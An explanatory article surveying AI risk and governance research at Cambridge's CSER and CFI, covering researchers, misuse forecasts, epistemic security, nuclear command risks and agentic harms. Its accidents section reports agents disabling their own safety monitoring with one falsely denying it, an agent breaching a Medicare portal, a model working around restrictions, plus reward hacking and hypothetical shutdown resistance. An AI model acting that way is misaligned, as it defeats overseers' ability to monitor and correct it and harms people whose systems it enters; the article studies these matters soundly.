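# AI risk and governance research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

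## Who does AI research at the centre, and how is it organised?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. It has worked on artificial intelligence since the 2010s. Much of that work is done in AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme CSER shares with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), another Cambridge centre, which studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI.

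Both centres are part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, as is a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). According to the Institute's *Our Research*, CSER studies extreme risks of many kinds, while CFI studies nearly every aspect of AI, from algorithmic transparency to automated warfare and consciousness. AI:FAR works where the two overlap. As of 2026, S. M. Amadae, a professor of international and global history, directs CSER, and Stephen Cave is academic director of CFI, according to the Institute's *Academic staff* list.

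### Why a centre for extreme risks took up AI

CSER set out its concerns about AI when the best-known AI systems played games. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, but it was a "narrow" system that could do nothing else without substantial redesign. CSER was concerned about what would follow if developers built systems that could learn a very broad range of tasks and beat people at many of them. It thought the change could be as large as the Industrial Revolution and could lead to catastrophe through accident or misuse. Accidents were a risk because designers already found it hard to make systems pursue the intended goals, and the same failure in a more powerful system would do far more damage. Misuse was a risk because advanced AI would be a major economic and military asset, so a malicious group might use it against others, and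 rivals hurrying to build it first might fall into an arms race. CSER acknowledged wide disagreement about when such systems would arrive but argued that useful work could begin anyway.

That reasoning does not quantify the danger. It is a good reason to do research but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular policy.

The systems CSER had in mind are now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. An article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*, used a stricter definition, on which AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can. A system could meet only the first definition, so people who disagree about whether AGI is near may only be using different definitions. A frontier model is easier to identify. It is a general-purpose AI model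 at or near the highest capability of its time, so an unchanged model can leave the frontier because a rival releases a better one. AI governance is the widest of these terms and covers the laws, institutions, norms and company practices that shape how people build and use AI.

### What the programme sets out to do

AI:FAR's stated aims are to understand which developments in AI might have long-lasting or extreme effects on society, to develop interventions that would steer those effects, and to work with partners in government, industry and civil society to get the resulting policies adopted. Since nobody knows how AI will develop, the programme looks for interventions that are "robustly beneficial across a range of potential futures" rather than the best one for a single forecast. An independent check on a developer's safety claims, for example, is useful whether AGI is two years away or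 thirty. However, this approach favours modest, general-purpose measures and gives little guidance when a government must choose between policies that suit different futures.

The research falls under three themes. The first, futures and foresight, covers technology forecasting, the study of wider social trends and the design of scenario methods. AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* describes two projects under this theme. The first is a role-playing exercise about AI strategy, which explores how technology, governments and civil society might affect one another as AI advances. It is in the same line of work as *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues. The second project studies the "mid-term", meaning the effects on society of AI that falls short of human-level intelligence. AI:FAR also puts much of its work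 on measuring AI under foresight, including papers on a metric for generality and on how to make AI systems predictable. The grouping makes sense because forecasting what AI will be able to do depends on measuring what it can already do.

The second theme is governance, ethics and responsible innovation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence begins its outline of this theme with the conduct of researchers: which norms should govern the publication of AI research, how research groups should collaborate, and how to put high-level ethical principles into practice. The theme also covers national and international rules. The third theme, safety, security and risk, covers both present problems, such as synthetic media, and the safety of systems that do not yet exist.

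Another project, Global Politics of AI, studies the geopolitics of AI and how its use affects international political systems. Kerry McInerney and Haydn Belfield co-chair it. CFI's overview of *AI: Futures and responsibility* places the project in two programmes, AI:FAR and AI: Narratives and Justice, so it brings together researchers on catastrophic risk and researchers whose starting point is social justice.

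### The researchers

Of the seven people whose names recur in this work, only Shahar Avin still appears to hold a staff post at CSER. The others are at CFI or have left Cambridge.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI:FAR, a joint programme of CSER and CFI. According to his University of Cambridge profile, he was the founding executive director of CSER and a co-founder of CFI. As of 2026, the Institute lists him as associate director and programme director at CFI. He works on foresight, the governance of frontier models and the geopolitics of advanced AI. According to a 2025 biography from SCAI, an AI conference in Singapore, he also leads projects that build cooperation on AI governance with research leaders in China, and co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference. SCAI mistakenly gave his title as "Director" of CSER in the biography's heading.

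Shahar Avin, an assistant research professor at CSER, studies how to prevent global catastrophes in general. His methods are workshops, agent-based models (simulations in which many simple actors interact) and, in the words of his University of Cambridge profile, "frequently asking naive questions". He was co-lead author of the two reports that did most to make the group known, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and a 2020 report on how developers can make claims that outsiders can verify.

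Haydn Belfield joined CSER in January 2017 as a research associate and project manager, and works mainly on the security implications of AI. His doctoral research at Oxford, titled "Bombs, Bugs, Bytes and Bots" in his Oxford profile, is on why arms control has worked better for some weapons than for others. He plans to apply lessons from nuclear, biological and cyber weapons to international rules for AI. By September 2025 he was a research fellow at CFI.

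Two other researchers worked on governance and have since left. Jess Whittlestone, a behavioural scientist by training, was a senior research fellow from 2018 to 2021 and deputy director of AI:FAR. CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021) describes her as a specialist in AI ethics and policy who is interested in what people can do now to make AI safe in the long term. She left to become head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British policy organisation, according to CLTR's announcement. Matthijs Maas, who has a doctorate in law, studied how global governance could adapt to extreme technological risks, particularly military AI and the effects of AI on international law. He is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and the author of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). LawAI's profile of him also lists him as an associate fellow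 of CFI, which is at Cambridge.

The remaining two measure AI systems. José Hernández-Orallo is, according to his own page, director of research at CFI and a research professor at Cambridge, on partial leave from the Universitat Politècnica de València. He studies how to measure intelligence in machines, in people and in combinations of the two. John Burden, a computer scientist, works on evaluating AI capability and generality and on how both relate to risk. He co-directs CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, to which Hernández-Orallo also belongs. CHIA still credits Burden with a CSER post, but CSER lists him as a former member of staff.

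AI:FAR is still active, and in 2026 the website of RUSI, a London defence think tank, still lists Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the programme's director. It formally remains a joint programme of CSER and CFI, but its staffing is now mainly from CFI, so attributing its recent output to CSER alone credits the smaller contributor.

The European Commission has also appointed three CFI academics, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that advises on the EU's AI Act and the risks of general-purpose models. The panel's members have nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. All three academics serve in a personal capacity.

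### From pandemic ethics to frontier developers

Around 2020 the programme's projects covered a wide range of subjects, and AI:FAR's *Research themes* lists the Covid-19 pandemic first. Asaf Tzachor, Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about the ethical problems of scaling up AI rapidly during a crisis. Cave and four colleagues wrote about the ethics of AI in pandemic management for a special issue commissioned by the World Health Organisation and the medical journal BMJ. Alexa Hagerty worked with researchers from two London institutes on AI and inequality in the response to Covid. She also ran six months of discussions with people in industry about responsible innovation and set up a project on how the public perceives emotion-recognition technology. Other projects dealt with AI in defence and global agriculture.

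AI:FAR now describes its work as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations that develop them. The end of the pandemic explains some of this change, but developments in the technology probably explain more. When each sector used its own narrow systems, it made sense to study AI in medicine and AI in farming separately. Once a single model can be used in both, the company that trains it makes many of the decisions that matter for safety, so it makes sense to study the company.

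The assumptions behind the foresight theme changed considerably between versions. The older one, which CFI still carried in September 2025, gives voice recognition and machine translation as examples of AI crossing a threshold. AI:FAR's own revised version cites frontier models that saturate benchmarks, scoring so high on standard tests that the tests no longer tell them apart. It also cites these models' progress on long tasks that require autonomy, and the use of language models in AI research. AI:FAR worries most about this last development as a forecasting problem, because systems that help build their successors could change the pace of everything else.

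The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence wrote in its description of Ó hÉigeartaigh's safety theme that many of AI's most transformative impacts "remain decades in the future". That timetable is now out of date. On 9 October 2026 the EU panel, where he does advisory work, held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, on whether humans can still monitor such models, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

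Some of the later agenda dates from the group's early work. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to organise a workshop on evaluating progress in AI at a European conference, where *Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone, won the best paper award. Miners once carried canaries because the birds reacted to gas before people did, and Cremer and Whittlestone looked for milestones in AI research that would give similar warning of a breakthrough. Hernández-Orallo, Avin, Whittlestone and others mapped known safety problems, such as inputs crafted to fool a system, onto different directions in AI research. The group therefore had earlier work to build on when general-purpose models arrived, and its work on measurement in particular runs through both periods.

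### Who deserves the credit

Few of the best-known reports are by Cambridge researchers alone. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has 26 authors. Miles Brundage is listed first and Avin second, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Belfield appear further down, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, is last. The 2020 report on verifiable claims has 59 authors. Belfield's Oxford profile lists him and Avin among its lead authors, with Brundage and Jasmine Wang, so Cambridge's share in it was large, but it can't fairly be called a CSER report because more than fifty other people also wrote it.

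CSER's share of the work is harder to judge in other papers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists Belfield third of 19 authors and Avin sixteenth. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, whose first author is Toby Shevlane, lists Avin thirteenth of 21 and Whittlestone fifth, but she had left Cambridge by then. CSER includes both papers among its AI resources, as research centres commonly do with anything a member helped to write. The order of names is a rough guide to who did the work, but it does not show who had the idea or who wrote which chapter.

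Researchers' affiliations also overlap. Belfield could be counted under three institutions, since he held his post at CSER while he was an associate fellow of CFI and a doctoral student at Oxford. Brundage, Markus Anderljung and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio all co-wrote both the 2020 report and the report on computing power, and all three now sit on the EU panel that Ó hÉigeartaigh is to chair. Agreement among these reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among groups that had worked separately.

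A few of the papers have relatively short author lists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, and Belfield alone wrote *Activism in the AI Community* (2020). *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), a short article in *Science* that followed the report on verifiable claims, has twelve authors, with Avin and Belfield listed first.

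## What dangers from AI has the centre studied, and which have appeared?

Researchers at CSER and their co-authors have studied three kinds of danger from AI: deliberate misuse, damage to systems that whole societies depend on, and accidents in which an AI system does something its developers did not want. By December 2026 there were documented cases of misuse and accidents, most with small effects. No event has yet tested the researchers' warnings about nuclear weapons.

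### Deliberate misuse

The research on misuse grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, chaired by Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER. The participants included specialists in cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. According to CSER, they considered automated hacking, targeted propaganda and autonomous weapons. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published their conclusions a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They counted any practice intended to compromise the security of a person, group or society as malicious. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers who cut corners on safety, although they considered such races a real and urgent threat.

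Their central argument is that AI could lower the labour cost of attacks. A criminal who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people fools very few of them, but the volume makes it profitable. Spear phishing, in which the attacker studies one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a colleague, works far more often, but it takes skilled work, so it is worthwhile only against valuable victims. In general, an attack is profitable when the probability of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. If AI does the research and the writing, each tailored message costs much less, and the attacker can send convincing messages to many people.

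Brundage and colleagues expected three changes to follow. Existing threats would expand, because more people could carry out attacks, including on victims who were once not worth the effort. New threats would appear, because software can imitate a voice or steer every drone in a swarm, and because the AI systems that defenders install have their own weaknesses. For instance, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign may cause a self-driving car to misread it. The typical attack would also become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

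From this reasoning, they expected automated phishing and hacking in digital security; attacks with drones and other robots in physical security; and mass surveillance, tailored propaganda and fake video in political security. At the time, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only of demonstrations by security researchers. In one, a system from the firm ZeroFox wrote tailored tweets that persuaded many users to click on a link. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest between hacking programs, but the winner did poorly when it later faced human experts.

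The predictions were also loose. They had no probabilities or firm dates, which makes them easy to confirm and hard to refute. The group considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, by early 2023, and wrote that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, spoke of "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*.

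### How the misuse forecasts have fared

The forecast about software flaws has proved the most accurate. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to speed up finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. In one of their fictional scenarios, large companies and governments use such tools first and become safer, but a year or two later criminals use the tools to infect hundreds of millions of devices.

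The first half of that scenario has happened. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Within five days attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). These events came more than three years after the end of the period the group had considered, though within Ó hÉigeartaigh's longer one. They also fit the group's expectation that defenders would tend to win where a solution is visible and needs little coordination. A patch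 is such a solution for a large company, but small firms that never install it remain vulnerable.

Political manipulation has appeared in a less automated form than the group imagined. The group expected AI to identify influential people on social networks and tailor messages to voters in swing districts. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 articles under those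 names. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. AI saved the operators labour on writing, but the text alone did not give them much reach, and they still relied on a research centre or a news outlet to make it believable.

Fake video and bots that pose as voters have also appeared in elections. A study by the Alan Turing Institute, the British institute for data science and AI, found bot farms that imitated real voters and spread fake celebrity endorsements, according to Digital Watch's *AI threats to democracy spark concern in new report*. The study found no concrete evidence that AI had changed the outcome of an election. Brundage and colleagues were right about the techniques. They wrote that it was unclear how far political bots shaped opinion, and the size of the effect is still unclear.

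The forecasts of physical attacks are the hardest to check. The group imagined a cleaning robot that recognises a finance minister and explodes, and swarms of drones that pick out individuals in a crowd by their faces. It thought attackers would have the advantage for some time, because drones and software are cheap and widely sold, while defences are expensive and protect only a few sites such as airports. Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with non-automated drones by 2018, so a later drone attack confirms the forecast only if autonomy let the attackers do something a human pilot could not.

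### Damage to shared systems

Propaganda can harm even people it doesn't fool, because they may stop trusting genuine reports. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote about what they called epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes that give it reliable information. CSER worked on this with the Alan Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body. In a series of workshops, participants invented crises and looked for points where bad information would delay a decision or prevent people from acting together.

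*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* describes several weaknesses that make this more likely. Competition for attention rewards striking claims over true ones, people form closed communities that reject whatever contradicts their views, and technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* applies the analysis to the Covid-19 pandemic, when false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the disease made a united public response harder. None of those claims needed AI to spread, so the pandemic is good evidence that the danger exists, but not of how much AI adds to it.

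Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, argued that the problem is getting worse, citing hyperrealistic fakes and growing distrust of governments and traditional news media. This report for the think tank Demos also drew on workshops about invented crises, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* explains. Such workshops can show how a failure might unfold, but not how often failures happen. Election studies cannot fill this gap, because a country may hold a normal election and still be unable to agree on the facts of an epidemic. Convincing fakes have appeared, as the group expected, but this evidence does not link them to a failed response to a crisis.

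Avin also studied nuclear weapons with S. M. Amadae, in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019), a chapter in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2019). They looked at the less guarded systems around nuclear command and delivery, such as communications satellites, planning simulators and the networks that bring news to officials. Most of the earlier literature dealt with AI inside the command and delivery systems themselves.

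They say nuclear deterrence has an "always/never" requirement. Authorised people must always be able to detect an attack and launch a response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. A state that adopts machine learning may undermine both conditions. Engineers protect a computer by limiting the ways an attacker can reach it, for example by disconnecting it from every network, but a system with complex autonomous behaviour needs many inputs. Its learned behaviour is also harder to inspect than rules that a programmer wrote. The danger is particularly serious where nuclear and conventional forces share a system. An attacker might disable a satellite believing that it served only conventional forces, and the other side might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack.

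A rival can also use machine learning to attack systems that don't use it. Avin and Amadae described a country that searches another's procurement records to learn which software its military runs, automatically scans that software for flaws, and disguises its intrusions as normal network traffic. In their other scenario, the country tries to weaken its rival's nuclear forces through persuasion. It sends stories of nuclear accidents to cautious people, tells supporters of small government what the weapons cost, and offers potential recruits other jobs. Such operations date back to the Cold War, but machine learning changes their cost and scale, as it does with phishing.

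They mainly recommended keeping machine learning and autonomy out of nuclear command and intelligence systems, and treating any conventional intelligence system that nuclear forces also use as if it were nuclear. They questioned the 2018 US policy of threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, because a state often cannot tell who attacked it and each new trigger is another way for a false alarm to start a war. They preferred an international norm against attacking nuclear systems, along with shared security practices. They argued that the United States would benefit if Russia's systems were secure, because it could lose the most if those systems malfunctioned.

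Avin and Amadae admitted that tracing a path from a hacked satellite to an unauthorised launch is difficult, and much of the relevant information is secret. One step in their first scenario, the automated search for flaws, is now real. SIPRI (2025) has since warned that military AI outside nuclear systems could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that opaque advice from software could push leaders towards acting. Such agreement among experts about a mechanism is weaker than evidence that it has operated. The advice on launch systems is still sound, because an error there could be catastrophic. The advice is harder to follow for conventional intelligence, where the military has more to gain from AI and even Avin and Amadae would accept a careful risk assessment instead of severe restrictions.

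### Accidents and loss of control

CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes a project on unintended harm from AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, funded it. José Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project, and John Burden joined in July 2020. Its main question was whether general systems are more dangerous than specialised ones. Unlike a translation program, which does one job, a home assistant may take on more and more jobs, each with its own ways to go wrong. The researchers also asked whether a general system of limited capability might be safer than a highly capable narrow one.

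Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh also examined whether safety researchers were studying the right systems. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) repeated their complaint from *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that researchers often analyse a safety problem within a single approach to AI. For example, researchers may study interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, without asking whether the same problem arises in other approaches.

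The group therefore separated artefacts, the kinds of system people build, from techniques, the methods they use to build them. Using research and media documents from AI Topics, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, it examined how safety research was spread across artefacts and techniques. The research was heavily concentrated on certain approaches and did too little to anticipate future systems. A map like this helps find gaps, but a gap is not always a danger, since researchers may have ignored a technique because it is harmless.

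Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, separated three qualities that people often combine under the word "intelligence": capability, generality and control. They ran no experiments, so their conclusions rest on definitions and argument. In their example, an agent (a simple program) must cross a grid to reach a goal square within a fixed number of steps, avoiding pits it cannot escape. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal. Plotting an agent's success rate against difficulty gives a curve. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is its steepness. If two agents have the same capability, the more general one solves nearly every grid up to a certain difficulty and almost none beyond it.

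Control here means how predictable the agent is, not how much power people have over it. For each grid it equals H<sub>max</sub> − H, where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the squares the agent is likely to visit, and H<sub>max</sub> is its highest possible value. Burden and Hernández-Orallo expected risk to rise with capability, because people cannot fully predict a system more able than they are, although they noted that very incompetent systems are dangerous too. Generality makes safety guarantees more laborious, but it also gives users assurance that the system will manage all the easy tasks. The two researchers claimed that greater control reduces risk, since an agent that rarely strays from a successful path is less likely to fall into a pit.

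That last argument has a gap, because Burden and Hernández-Orallo average control only over grids where the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate they tolerate. An agent in a pit cannot succeed, so the risk on those grids is already no more than δ. Any larger risk must come from grids where the agent fails more often than that, which the measure of control leaves out. An agent could walk into a pit on every one of those grids and still have a perfect score for control. They did acknowledge a related limit, that predictability makes a system safer only if its goals are safe.

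By 2023 researchers could study real agents, which were language models that could use websites and other software. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) examines the harm such systems might do. The first author, Alan Chan, was at Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Fourteen of the 22 authors were at Cambridge, but only Burden listed CSER as his affiliation, so the centre's share of the credit is small.

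"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" identifies four features that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination. The first is underspecification, where people set a goal without specifying how to reach it. The second is directness of impact, or how far the system acts without a person in between. The third is goal-directedness, where the system behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective. The fourth is long-term planning, where it makes a series of decisions that depend on one another. A search engine leaves most of the work of a literature review to its user. A program that accepts a topic, finds the papers and compiles the review by itself is more of an agent, and its user no longer chooses which papers are relevant. The paper stresses that people remain responsible for what such systems do.

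Chan and colleagues expected some harms to build up slowly. A single rent-setting algorithm, for example, may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. Institutions might also hand over one decision after another to AI until nobody understood the whole system, or a few companies might gain most of the power. Other harms would come from reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. The researchers were also concerned about instrumental goals, such as acquiring money or avoiding being switched off, which are useful for almost any purpose. Some language models expressed such goals more often after further reinforcement learning, but the researchers warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

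One objection was that AI products often fail, so companies would hesitate to deploy more independent ones. The group replied that hype and investment would outweigh this, and that developers would overcome the remaining limitations or ignore them. Events have supported that reply. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of this only in September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The breach was automated hacking, which the 2018 report had predicted, but from criminals and hostile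 states.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, as one would expect from a goal-directed system whose users have not specified the steps. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the suspension reduces the directness of the model's impact but leaves the model's other features unchanged.

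Two further OpenAI cases come closer to showing an instrumental goal. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An over-persistent agent would disable monitoring that got in the way of its task, while an agent with a goal of escaping oversight would also disable monitoring that didn't interfere with the task. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

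The 19 cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because the count leaves out tasks that went well and incidents that nobody noticed. Better incident reporting would help with that, but not much with the slow harms, because an institution that gradually hands its decisions to software may never have an incident to report.

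## Can near-term and catastrophic concerns about AI be pursued together?

People who work on the harms of AI tend to belong to one of two groups. One studies harms that AI already causes, such as racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole, breaches of privacy and mass surveillance. The other studies extreme dangers from more advanced systems, including human extinction. Baum (2018) called these factions "presentist" and "futurist" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. There is hostility between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) write in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that some presentists regard talk of superhuman AI as a distraction from real problems, while some futurists think their own problems matter far more than all the others.

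Researchers at CSER and CFI have argued since 2019 that people concerned about near-term AI problems and people concerned about catastrophic ones should work together. They have made a good case that the problems overlap. It is much less clear whether the two groups compete for money and political attention, because the best evidence is about public opinion.

### Why the division misleads

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for pursuing the two together in a short article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They defined near-term concerns as immediate or imminent ones with fairly clear players, and long-term concerns as less certain. They acknowledged that separate communities had formed around the two. According to CSER's notice of the article, they considered this divide a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections.

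One connection is path dependence: early choices about a technology can limit later ones. For example, if a government lets the police use facial recognition without a warrant, police forces buy the equipment, companies come to rely on the contracts, and a later government finds the practice hard to end. People who worry only about the distant future therefore have a reason to care about today's rules, and people drafting those rules have a reason to ask whether they will still work when AI is more capable. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded CSER, drew on the same point in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) and argued that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, so ignoring either would needlessly handicap them.

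The groups also share technical problems. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which police forces hand more and more decisions to AI trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls, and the forces stop training people to do the work. But the system can also lower the figure by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. A sufficiently capable system might resist being switched off, because reported crime would rise again if people took back control. Predictive policing software already has this fault on a smaller scale. Researchers working on bias and on loss of control both need a way to train systems on what people care about instead of a convenient substitute.

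Work on near-term and catastrophic concerns doesn't always overlap. Removing bias from one company's hiring software, for example, may do nothing to keep a far more capable system under control. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a good reason to look for overlap before setting priorities, but a funder may still find little between two projects.

### Four differences behind two labels

Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI, thought the labels caused some of the trouble. Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four things that people run together:

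- Capabilities: whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or give priority to the largest.

All four are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts are about time, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives for choosing a subject.

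Some research on surveillance fits neither label. Facial recognition already exists, and China has used it to monitor Uyghurs and other minorities, so the capabilities are near-term. The impacts range from the immediate to the very distant. People lose their privacy today, and Clarke and Whittlestone feared that a group could use AI to find and suppress its opponents and so stay in power for a very long time. The monitoring is well documented, but a permanent regime is speculative. The harm ranges in extremity from the mistreatment of a minority to a worldwide totalitarian state. A researcher who asks whether today's cameras could keep a dictatorship in power for a century is studying a current capability with a distant impact that is uncertain but extreme.

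Prunkl and Whittlestone worked mostly on the medium- and long-term impacts of fairly ordinary AI, because other researchers had neglected the subject. They gave an example of the confusion the labels cause. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. The two men disagreed about how important and practical it was to work on the problem now.

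The label "near-term" has since become a poor way to separate other concerns about AI from catastrophic ones, because some predictions now place catastrophe in the near term too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticised two recent publications for asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

Clearer terms can remove misunderstandings, but some of the disagreement is about values. Someone who believes society should help the worst-off first will probably work on fairness, however likely a catastrophe is. Others think people alive today have no special claim over those who will live later. The four dimensions help these people see where they differ, but don't settle how a funder should divide a budget between their priorities.

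### Present systems with lasting effects

Sam Clarke of CFI and Whittlestone, who by then listed CSER as her affiliation, surveyed the literature for effects of AI that many future generations would feel. They looked for anything that could change the odds of a global catastrophe or extinction, fix some feature of the world in place for an extremely long time, or permanently change how good life is. They found possible effects of these kinds in five areas.

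They expected AI to speed up science but could not tell whether this would do more good than harm, since the same progress could help people cure diseases or make pathogens. They were more pessimistic about conflict, because more investment was going into capabilities that make war likelier than into tools for cooperation. They considered more extreme inequality a real possibility, because companies with the most data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers and so acquire still more of these resources. They saw more reason for concern than for optimism about how AI would affect people's ability to judge information. They thought humanity could gain or lose control over its future, depending heavily on whether AI can be made to pursue the goals its designers intend.

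Clarke and Whittlestone did not estimate probabilities, and the literature they used was uneven. They had particular difficulty finding research on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. Some of their pessimism may therefore reflect what scholars choose to write about. In 2022 they described failures of AI to follow its designers' intentions as amusing anecdotes, a description that no longer fits cases such as the Medicare breach.

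*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms could also contribute to catastrophe indirectly, by worsening other existential risks. For example, a society that has lost trust in public health advice would cope worse with an engineered pandemic. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper leaves estimates of its likelihood to later research.

Researchers who accept these links still have to decide how far ahead to look. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* recommends 5 to 15 years. Work on present harms tends to follow scandals, while work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a new technology are hard to predict early on and hard to change later. People may be able to both foresee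 and prevent effects that are 5 to 15 years away.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix of Eindhoven University of Technology and Matthijs Maas of CSER looked for things that people focused on near-term AI concerns and those focused on catastrophic ones could do together while they still disagreed. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people settle on a particular policy and leave their reasons aside. This suits cases where a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

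Some of the disputes they had in mind are about evidence, such as whether the failures of today's AI are small-scale examples of how advanced systems will go wrong. The 2026 cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring make that extrapolation easier to defend, although they were far less severe than extinction.

Stix and Maas suggested four areas for agreement: norms for publishing risky research, rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and limits on surveillance and manipulation. People concerned with near-term harms and people concerned with catastrophic risks could support the same restriction on surveillance for different reasons. The first group wants to protect citizens from companies and governments that watch them now, while the second fears "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

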